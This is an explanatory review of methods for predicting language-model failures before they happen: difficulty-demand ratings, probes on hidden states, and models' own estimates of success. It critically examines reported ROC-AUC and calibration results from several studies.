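The researchers rated 16,108 inputs from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 subject models on them. For each subject model, they trained a *random forest*, a set of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the graded inputs. A tree might check whether an input's applied science rating is above 3, then whether its logical reasoning rating is above 2, and so on until it reaches a small group of similar training inputs. The tree's prediction is the share of that group that the subject model passed, and the forest averages its trees' predictions.

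The paper's supplement also gives a simple formula that can be worked through by hand for one input. It uses the subject model's *ability* on each scale, which is the demand level at which the model has a 50% chance of success when no other demand is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If a model has ability *a* on a scale and the input has demand *d*, the formula gives the chance of meeting that demand as 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)).

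The example input is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. The table shows the question's published ratings and the resulting chances of success for an imaginary model with an ability of 4 on every scale.

| Rating | Scales | Chance of meeting each demand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | applied sciences | 27% |
| 4 | natural sciences | 50% |
| 3 | verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality | 73% |
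| 2 | attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume | 88% |
| 1 | verbal expression, knowing what one does not know | 95% |
| 0 | abstraction, modelling minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social sciences | 98% |

The formula combines these 18 chances with the chance of a correct guess, *g*:

Predicted success = { [Σ (chance of meeting each demand)^r + g^r] / 19 }^(1/r)

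With *r* = 1 this is an ordinary average, and smaller values of *r* give more weight to the lowest chances. The researchers got the best rankings with *r* = 0.25. For an open-ended question, *g* is 0 and the imaginary model's predicted chance of success is 66%. With four answer options, *g* is 0.25 and the prediction rises to 77%.

The example also shows a weakness of the formula. The model has only a 27% chance of meeting the applied science demand, but the many easy demands raise the prediction. The formula would also give a model certain to meet every demand only an 81% chance of passing an open-ended question, because the guessing term is zero. Averaged over the 15 subject models, the formula reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.76. The random forest reaches 0.84 on the same collection, since it can learn which demands matter most and how they interact.

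### Results on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The researchers compared the demand ratings with two predictors that work directly from the text. One was a random forest trained on averaged GloVe vectors, and the other was Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the graded inputs. They evaluated all three predictors on the same three tests. The easiest test used new inputs from the tasks in the training data. A harder test left out whole tasks, such as the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, although other parts of the same benchmark could remain in the training data. The hardest test left out whole benchmarks.

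Each cell of the table gives ROC-AUC followed by *expected calibration error*. To calculate this error, the researchers sorted the predictions into ten probability ranges and measured the gap between the average prediction and the actual pass rate in each range. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of inputs in each range. An error of 0.04 means the predicted probabilities differ from the actual pass rates by about four percentage points on average.

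| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, random forest | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| GloVe vectors, random forest | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranks inputs as well as the demand ratings do, but its probabilities are less accurate. The demand ratings have a clear advantage on new benchmarks. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that predictors did worse on unfamiliar inputs and that the best combinations of model and predictor changed.

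The averages in the table give more weight to subject models with higher accuracy, and they don't show a large difference between types of model. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings beat the fine-tuned Llama by about 0.08 on average for the nine subject models without built-in reasoning, but by only 0.02 for the six reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate subject model, the two predictors score almost the same, at 0.710 and 0.704. The researchers suggest that the collection has too few very hard inputs for strong models. o1 passed 84% of it, and today's leading models are considerably stronger than o1.

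GPT-4o was the most predictable subject model, with a ROC-AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. *ADeLe*, a summary on Microsoft's website, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks, apparently referring to this figure. But ROC-AUC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct, and GPT-4o's ROC-AUC falls to 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

GPT-4o remained the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, rated the inputs, so its high figure is probably not due mainly to GPT-4o having rated the inputs itself. Cleaner labels may have contributed. The researchers used two language models as graders and removed about 12% of the inputs because the graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. They did not apply this filter to the other subject models' answers.

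The random forest trains in about four seconds per subject model, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. But the four seconds don't include the 18 ratings that GPT-4o must produce for each new input. Each rating can use up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, for a total of up to 18,000, while the researchers limited the answers of subject models without built-in reasoning to 2,000. Predicting whether a single run will fail could therefore cost more than the run itself. The method is more economical when one set of ratings serves many subject models.

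### Difficulty or topic?

A text predictor can get a high ROC-AUC by identifying where an input comes from. Suppose a subject model passes 90 of 100 inputs from one benchmark and 10 of 100 from another. A predictor that gives every input from the first benchmark the same high score, and every input from the second the same low score, has a ROC-AUC of 0.90 over the 200 inputs, even though it cannot separate harder inputs from easier ones within either benchmark.

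Testing on benchmarks left out of training exposes this. The same predictor, trained only on the hard benchmark, predicts that every input from the easy one will fail, and if trained only on the easy benchmark, it predicts that every input from the hard one will pass. Ranking all 200 inputs together by these predictions gives a ROC-AUC of 0.10. The GloVe predictor has a milder form of the problem. For GPT-4o, its ROC-AUC drops from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.40 on new benchmarks, where it ranks passes as riskier than failures more often than not. Word vectors mostly describe the topic, and the link between topic and failure in the training benchmarks did not hold in the new ones.

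Demand ratings are a possible answer to this objection, because a rating of 4 for logical reasoning is supposed to mean the same in a law exam as in a puzzle. One comparison in the supplement supports this particularly well because both methods use a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model fine-tuned on the text reaches 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.69 on new benchmarks. When the instruction-tuned version rates the demands and a random forest makes the prediction, the figures are 0.80 and 0.71. The ratings lose some information that helps on familiar tasks but keep more of the information that carries over to new ones.

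Much of this benefit may come simply from asking how difficult the input is. The researchers also had GPT-4o give each input a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5. A random forest using only this rating reached 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. That is about the same as the fine-tuned Llama on new benchmarks and 0.05 below the full set of ratings. For two of the reasoning models, the single rating did slightly better than the full set. Other researchers estimate one difficulty value per input from the text and use it for every subject model.

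The ratings can still partly reveal which benchmark an input came from. Unguessability, for example, depends on the number of answer options, which is often the same throughout a benchmark. A random forest using only unguessability, atypicality and volume reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. But the other 16 ratings predict almost as well without these three, since leaving them out lowered the result on new benchmarks only from 0.75 to 0.73.

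ROC-AUC over a mixture of benchmarks also does not measure how well the ratings rank inputs within one benchmark, where the topic and format vary less. Someone with a single application, such as answering medical questions, needs that kind of ranking.

The ratings don't capture some small differences between inputs. For example, two wordings of the same question will usually get identical ratings, even if the subject model passes one and fails the other. A predictor that uses only the ratings must then give both wordings the same score.

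## Predicting from the model's activations on the input

A probe is a small classifier that uses a subject model's hidden state, usually the one at the last prompt token in one layer, to predict whether the model will pass an input. Unlike demand ratings, hidden states differ between two wordings of the same question, so a probe can score the two wordings differently.

Researchers train the probe on graded inputs, as they would a text-based predictor, without changing the subject model. Most of these probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and add up the results.

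### From a hidden state to a score

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a very simple way of finding the weights. They averaged the hidden states of all the inputs the model passed (μ_pass) and of all the inputs it failed (μ_fail), then subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_pass − μ_fail

This *difference-of-means direction* points from the average failure to the average pass. The score of a new input with hidden state *h* is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint *m* between the two averages:

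score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 2) for passes and (1, −2) for failures. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new input at (3.5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so its score is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. The positive score means the input is closer to the average pass than to the average failure.

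Logistic regression searches for the weights that best predict the training labels, and its output is a probability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The number *b* raises or lowers all the predictions together. Unlike the difference of means, logistic regression accounts for how much the hidden states vary within each class. It can give little weight to a number that differs between passes and failures on average but also varies widely among the passes. But it can overfit. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, often more than there are graded inputs, so some set of weights will usually fit the training labels perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights or first compress the hidden states to fewer numbers.

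The token position also matters. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy from the activations of the first output token. The model has started its answer by then, so this is not quite prediction before generation.

### Choosing the layer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA only for choosing the layer. They tried every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones, and kept the one with the highest ROC-AUC in cross-validation. Early layers predicted poorly, and results levelled off around the middle layers. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

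Trying every layer on the test set and reporting the best result is an error because it always biases the reported ROC-AUC upward. Suppose 30 layers all have a true ROC-AUC of 0.70, and the test set is small enough to give each estimate a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest estimate would be about 0.76 on average. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states.

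Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, avoided this error with *nested cross-validation* on 444 programming problems, using the model Qwen3-4B. In each of 50 repetitions, Di Cicco held out 20% of the problems, chose the layer and the penalty strength by cross-validation on the other 80%, and tested the resulting probe once on the held-out 20%. The average ROC-AUC was 0.881. The eight layers compared performed almost equally well, so choosing on the test set would have changed the result little. The error matters more when there are more candidates or the test set is smaller.

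Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared a probe on the best of 29 layers with the best of four text-only predictors. Kazei warns that this gives the probe a small advantage even if the hidden states contain no useful information, so a lead of one or two percentage points means little.

### P(IK), an early predictor of this kind

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they can answer a question. The researchers added a *head*, a small extra output layer, to make this prediction at the last token of the question, and fine-tuned the whole model together with the head. Unlike training a probe, this also changes the model's hidden states.

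To create the labels, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown, which trained the head to predict a success rate.

A model with 52 billion parameters, trained only on TriviaQA to predict whether it would answer correctly, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic. It did much worse on other new tasks, with 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 0.61 on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. Its probabilities on LAMBADA were uniformly too low, and their Brier score of 0.43 was worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Training on all these tasks except GSM8K raised the ROC-AUC to 0.85 on LAMBADA, 0.88 on Python functions and 0.75 on GSM8K.

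The prediction did change with information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training questions came without articles.

### A direction learned from trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a direction learned from TriviaQA works on other questions, using six models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They built three new sets of questions from public tables, about the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities are in, and the countries that won Olympic events. They also used simple arithmetic questions and GSM8K.

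Each table cell gives the ROC-AUC of the direction, then that of a text-only predictor (a logistic regression on OpenAI text embeddings). Both were fitted on TriviaQA.

| Subject model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
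| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.40 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 |

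The direction transfers well to questions about people, cities and simple arithmetic, less well to questions about Olympic medals, and hardly at all to GSM8K. A direction computed from about 2,500 trivia questions performed as well as one computed from the full set of 48,540, and 160 questions were enough for a usable direction.

The researchers also report the ROC-AUC at the best layer for each test collection. They describe the difference from the layer chosen on TriviaQA as small. This is true for trivia, cities and medals, where the gain is at most about 0.05, but on arithmetic the ROC-AUC for the 70B Llama model rises from 0.84 to 0.98. On GSM8K the average over the six models rises from 0.56 to 0.62, and the best layer for Ministral is layer 2, near the start of the model. Because these layers were chosen using the test collection, the higher figures show what a better layer could achieve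 but are not a fair estimate of performance on new data.

Despite the result on GSM8K, hidden states do contain some information about success in mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K and got ROC-AUCs between 0.63 and 0.77, depending on the model. Probes trained on harder mathematics problems reached about 0.7 on GSM8K for six of their seven models or settings. The direction learned from trivia seems to capture mainly whether the model can recall a fact, which matters little for a word problem. The labels also differed between the studies, since the models of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues passed only 11% to 44% of GSM8K, while those of Lugoloobi and colleagues passed at least 76% by majority vote.

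Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, which counted as failures. These questions tended to have even lower scores than the ones the models got wrong, so part of the ROC-AUC comes from detecting that the model is about to decline. Kazei found that detecting an upcoming refusal is easier than predicting a wrong answer. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, a probe separated upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers with a ROC-AUC of 0.94 and beat the best text-only predictor by 7 percentage points of accuracy. When predicting correct answers, the probe led by at most 3 points, which is within the noise.

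### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained logistic regression probes to predict success on mathematics and coding problems. They used validation data to choose the layer and the token position, which they picked from several at the end of the prompt, where chat software adds markers after the user's text. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the probes predicted whether the majority vote of a model's answers would be correct. Their ROC-AUC was between 0.84 and 0.86 for every model except a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, for which it was 0.74. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, where a pass meant at least one correct program in five attempts, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91.

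The researchers report that probes become less reliable when a model reasons for longer, based on results from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three reasoning levels. The average ROC-AUC across MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.78 at the low level to 0.64 at the high level. The results for the individual benchmarks show a different pattern. The table also includes problems from the AMC, a competition for school students.

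| Test set | Problems | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

There is no decline on MATH. The AMC results are better evidence of a decline, because they come from nearly 3,000 problems. Most of the drop in the average comes from AIME, where the model at the high level passed 28 of the 30 problems, so each of the two failures accounts for half of the pairs in the ROC-AUC. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The small AIME sample also weakens the paper's suggestion that a small neural network can recover the lost information. The network averaged 0.76 at the high level, but its entire advantage over the linear probe came from AIME, and it did worse than the probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

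The effect of the decoding rule is also less clear than it appears from the averages. The lower ROC-AUC of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under majority voting comes mostly from AIME, where it dropped from 0.91 to 0.71. The model had passed only two AIME problems with greedy decoding. On MATH, the two rules gave nearly the same ROC-AUC, 0.837 and 0.838.

Validation results can also be misleading. For GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level on GSM8K, the chosen probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.92 on the validation set and 0.63 on the test set, although both sets contained more than 1,000 problems. The choice of layer alone can't explain a gap that large.

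### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Each AMC problem has a difficulty score based on the results of students who took the competition. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict this human difficulty and another to predict the model's own success rate. They scored both sets by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and 0 if it is unrelated to the real order. The probes for human difficulty reached 0.83 to 0.87, while those for the model's success rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64. For GPT-OSS-20B, the success-rate probes' correlation fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning level to 0.40 at the high level, while the human-difficulty probes' correlation hardly changed.

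Measurement may explain some of this gap. With five runs per problem, the measured success rate of GPT-OSS-20B can take only six values. At the high level, the model passed 84% of the AMC problems by majority vote, which suggests that many were tied at or near five out of five. Noise and ties limit the correlation that any probe can reach.

Human and model difficulty appear to differ, however. At every reasoning level, probes trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the human difficulty score did. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer solutions to problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Someone who uses human difficulty ratings to decide which inputs to check would therefore often check the wrong ones.

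Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the probes to choose which model or setting should answer each problem. On MATH, routing among five options matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning level, at about 70% lower cost. However, the medium level alone reached 91.4% at 71% lower cost, so an operator could have saved about as much without a probe. On AIME 2025, routing matched the best setting at 37% lower cost.

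### What a successful probe shows

The hidden state also encodes the question, so a probe may, like a text predictor, only recognize types of questions that the model usually fails. To test whether the hidden state also contains information about the model's own abilities, researchers can train a text-only predictor on the same training inputs and compare it with the probe on the same test inputs. The probe must do better to show that the hidden state adds information, but it may do better only because the text-only predictor is weak.

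Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran this control, with mixed results. On new TriviaQA questions, logistic regression on text embeddings beat the direction for five of the six models. XGBoost on the same embeddings beat it for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11. On the other factual collections, the direction was usually better, which they take as evidence that hidden states contain information about the model's own competence. This is plausible, but a simple average may also transfer better than a classifier with thousands of fitted weights. They could have tested this by fitting a difference-of-means direction to the text embeddings, but they did not.

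Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with two text-only predictors, one using prompt length and the other using TF-IDF, which counts words but gives less weight to those that appear in many inputs. On MATH the probes beat TF-IDF by 0.06 to 0.08. Word counts are a weak control, and a text embedding or a fine-tuned language model might have narrowed this gap. Di Cicco controlled only for prompt length, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.66 by itself. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, the probe still reached 0.84, but it could have used other features of the text.

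How well the text alone predicts success depends on the dataset. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, predicted the successes of Llama-3-8B with a text encoder of 23 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. On the factual questions of ParaRel, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.83, against 0.89 for a neural network probe on Llama's hidden states. Llama passed nearly all the questions in some subjects and nearly none in others, so recognizing the subject was often enough to predict the result. When the test questions came from new subjects, the text encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, which doubled the probe's lead. On another dataset, which requires long answers, the probe's lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 on new subjects.

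How much a probe improves on text-only predictors also depends on the model. Kazei tested probes on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with equal numbers of passes and failures. The probe was more accurate than the best text-only predictor by 4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Size does not explain the difference, because the probe's lead was only 6 points for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suggests that the cause is Llama's later training, in which its developers taught it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. Most of the probe's lead for Llama remained after Kazei removed the refusals from the test. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about how well a probe will work for another.

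### Comparison with another model's hidden states

Another way to test for self-knowledge is to replace the subject model's hidden states with those of a different language model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* included an early test of this kind, though it did not use a text-only predictor. The researchers fine-tuned two models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training data. Each was trained to predict A's results and, separately, B's. Both models predicted A's results with a ROC-AUC of 0.863. For B's results, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846. So only B predicted its own results better than the other model did, and the difference was small.

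Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Masked by Consensus*, using probes on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They averaged the ROC-AUC over layers so that the choice of layer could not favour either side. On complete test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage over those of the best other model. The researchers point out that any two of these models both pass or both fail about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so information that helps predict whether Gemma will pass also helps predict whether Llama will.

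They then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models had opposite results. In mathematics, a model's own hidden states still had no advantage over the other model's, but on factual questions they now had an advantage of about 5%. This shows that hidden states contain some information specific to one model. But the test puts the other model's hidden states at a disadvantage. The subject model passes exactly when the other model fails, so any information about the other model's success makes predictions about the subject model worse. The 5% therefore does not measure how much a model's own hidden states help on ordinary inputs, where nobody knows in advance which questions the models will disagree on.

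Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Generalized Correctness Models* by fine-tuning whole models. Llama3-70B predicted its own success on exam questions with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama passes about 78% of these questions, so always predicting a pass would have been about as accurate. We therefore can't tell from these two figures whether either model had learned to recognize the failures.

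If another model's hidden states predict about as well on ordinary test sets, an operator may also be able to train a probe for a commercial model whose activations are not available. The operator could run an open model on each input and train the probe on the open model's hidden states, using the commercial model's graded results as labels. The experiments by Ashuach and colleagues support this only for open models, most of them similar in size.

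## Asking the model to estimate its own chance of success

A self-estimate is the chance of success a model gives when it is shown a task and asked how likely it is to solve it. In the Python experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the prompt contained the full exercise, an instruction not to solve it yet, and a warning that the model might have to solve it later and that failing then would be a very costly mistake. The model had to reply with only a percentage, its chance of succeeding in a single attempt. It wrote its program in response to a separate prompt, so it could not see the program when making the estimate.

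### When the estimate is really an attempt

A reasoning model may solve the task in its hidden reasoning even if instructed not to. Its estimate can then take as much compute as an ordinary answer, and the ROC-AUC partly measures how well the model checks its own work.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve various problems and checked the replies for signs of solving, such as numbered steps and mathematical notation. On competition mathematics, reasoning models often worked through the problem before answering yes or no.

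Barkan and colleagues prevented this by switching hidden reasoning off, which they call a significant limitation. Another solution is to choose tasks too long to solve in hidden reasoning. In a further experiment, they used about 500 software repair tasks that require many commands, and let some of the models reason. The reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their own success. The models gave their first estimate after running one command, so even that estimate was not quite a prediction made before starting the task.

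### Overconfidence and ranking

Barkan and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families on the 1,140 Python exercises. All the models were overconfident, meaning that their average estimate was higher than the share of exercises they solved, but most ranked the exercises better than chance. The paper plots their ROC-AUCs without listing the values. Within the Claude family, more capable models tended to rank the exercises better and were less overconfident. The other two families showed no such trends. Most Claude models still had a lower ROC-AUC than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so the Claude trends may not hold for current models.

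A second experiment shows that a model can correct the effects of overconfidence without ranking tasks any better. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts to write programs. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the model could decline. Half the contracts were for exercises the model could solve. After each accepted contract, the researchers told the model whether it had succeeded and kept this record in the prompt.

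If a model accepts a share *h* of the contracts it can fulfil and a share *f* of those it cannot, its expected profit per contract is (*h* − *f*)/2 dollars. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average. One that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others earns 20 cents per contract, and one that chooses perfectly earns 50 cents. On a ROC plot, *h* − *f* is the height of the curve above the diagonal at the chosen threshold. A model can therefore earn more by becoming more selective, even if it still ranks the contracts in the same order.

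By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the offers, and its profit rose, but its ROC-AUC did not improve. Its estimates of its chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it also became less willing to accept a contract at a given estimate. GPT 4.1's ROC-AUC rose slightly, but it accepted about as many contracts as before and its profit stayed near zero.

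Self-estimates can also be both overconfident and poor at separating successes from failures. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, the average stated confidence halfway through was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. The paper concludes that uncertainty early in such a task cannot predict failure. Overconfidence doesn't explain this result, because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. The agents gave these estimates during the task, when they had more information than they would have had before starting.

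### Asking about effort or ability

Asking a different question might produce a better ranking. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things: the effort they had spent, their understanding of the task, their ability to solve it, how pleasant it was, and its effects on their goals and self-esteem. They used 38 tasks from eight areas, including mathematics, coding and understanding people. They treat the ratings only as possible predictors and do not assume that the models feel anything.

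Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, while ratings of pleasantness, goals and self-esteem predicted it poorly. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised ROC-AUC by about 0.08 to 0.10 on the standard tasks and 0.07 to 0.09 on the hard ones. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Confidence was one of the seven, so the gain could not be negative. The advantage of effort is more convincing because it appeared in many models and effort was most often the best predictor within individual areas.

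However, the models gave all these ratings after answering. A model that has just written a long solution can base its effort rating on that solution, but a model predicting its success before it answers can't.

Only one experiment in the paper collected ratings before the models answered. Six models rated their confidence, effort or ability before each hard question, and could then decline to answer it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 28.2% of the questions when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it was right on 35.2% of the questions it answered after rating its confidence, and 39.4% after rating its effort. The GPT model's accuracy was almost the same after rating confidence (45.6%) and effort (45.7%). Llama 3.3 70B was slightly less accurate after rating effort than after rating confidence.

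These percentages may also reflect changes in the answers themselves. DeepSeek V3.2 answered 38.2% of the questions correctly when it had to answer them all, and 53.4% of those it chose to answer after considering confidence, effort and ability together. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.479 for the model's decisions to decline. F1 combines the share of declined questions that the model would have failed with the share of all failures that it declined. If the answers had stayed the same, accuracy could have been at most 47% with this F1 score, even if the model would have failed every question it declined. Assuming that both figures cover the same questions, some of the improvement must have come from better answers.

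The paper's main results for this experiment don't include ROC-AUC, so they don't show how much better effort ranks inputs in advance. Gemini 3.0 Flash and the open models gave more informative ratings when they considered effort or ability, according to a measure based on accuracy at different rates of answering. But they rarely declined the questions they were likely to fail. As in the contract experiment, how well a model ranked inputs was separate from whether it acted on the ranking.

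### Predicting a judge's grade

For open-ended tasks, a model can predict the grade that another model will give its answer. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan et al., 2026) tested this with 11 models and five datasets, on subjects such as medicine, competition mathematics and scientific programming. Given a question, each model predicted whether its answer would be "great", "ok" or "bad". Llama 3.3 70B graded the actual answers and could see any reference answers in the dataset.

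Without further help, the smaller models typically did no better than guessing. Reasoning models often did better, but they could reason before predicting, so they may have solved some questions first. Each model then received a report card with its most common grade on each collection. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the share of correct predictions by an average of 55 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same model on its past grades raised it by 52 points. For the smaller MobileLLM 0.9B, neither method helped on average.

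These improvements do not show that a model can tell which questions within a collection it will fail. If nearly all its answers to competition problems are bad, it can predict "bad" every time and nearly always be right without ranking the problems. The report card makes this easy because it describes the same five collections used for testing. The largest improvement, 91 points, was on the competition problems, of which the test set had only about eight. Ashley and colleagues measured accuracy, not ROC-AUC, so their results are hard to compare with the other studies'.

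### Does the estimate reflect the particular model?

A model might give good estimates because it recognizes tasks that are hard for language models in general, or because it has information about its own strengths and weaknesses. ROC-AUC alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Neither kind of knowledge would let a model predict which of several attempts at the same task will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) studies agents that state their confidence at every step. It uses one ROC-AUC to compare average confidence between tasks and another to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. An estimate made before the first action can rank tasks, but its expected ROC-AUC for attempts at a single task is 0.5, because every attempt starts from the same information.

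Moran and Whiting tested whether the ranking of tasks is specific to each model. They reasoned that if a model has knowledge of its own abilities, its estimates should contain information that other models' estimates lack. Each of the 20 models first gave one yes-or-no estimate for each question on six benchmarks. For a closer comparison, they picked one representative model for each benchmark, or two for SQuAD, and asked each one 20 times, using the share of "yes" replies as its score.

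The table compares the ROC-AUC of this score with three alternatives. The consensus is the average of all the models' single estimates about themselves. The question features are 19 simple properties of the text, such as its length and reading level. The last column adds features of the explanation the model wrote before answering yes or no, such as the number of hedging words.

| Benchmark, subject model | Own estimate | Consensus | Question features | Question and explanation |
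|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

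On the legal questions, Gemini's own estimate was no better than chance, while the question features reached a ROC-AUC of 0.662. Adding Gemini's explanation raised this to 0.788, so the explanation contained useful information that was missing from the yes-or-no reply. On every benchmark, longer explanations tended to come before failures.

GPT-4o predicted its own success much better on SQuAD, a set of factual questions from which the researchers had removed the Wikipedia passages. Its estimates had a ROC-AUC of 0.731, while the question features were no better than chance at 0.502, so the estimates must have reflected more than length and wording. But the consensus of the other models' estimates about themselves predicted GPT-4o's success about equally well, at 0.751.

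The comparison features become available at different times. The question features require no output from the subject model. The explanation is output, but the model provides it with the estimate, before its official attempt. If the model solves the problem in the explanation, however, the prediction is no longer made in advance. Moran and Whiting also trained classifiers that are not forecasts, because they read the answer itself. These reached 0.861 for Gemini and 0.691 for GPT-4o.

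The classifiers also have the advantage of training on graded answers from the same subject model, which the self-estimates do not. LegalBench combines many legal tasks, so a classifier may only be recognizing which task a question belongs to. In the other six rows, the question features are at most 0.004 better than the self-estimate, and often much worse, so simple features of the question explain the self-estimates poorly. The consensus is a stronger competitor and does better than the self-estimate in six of the seven rows.

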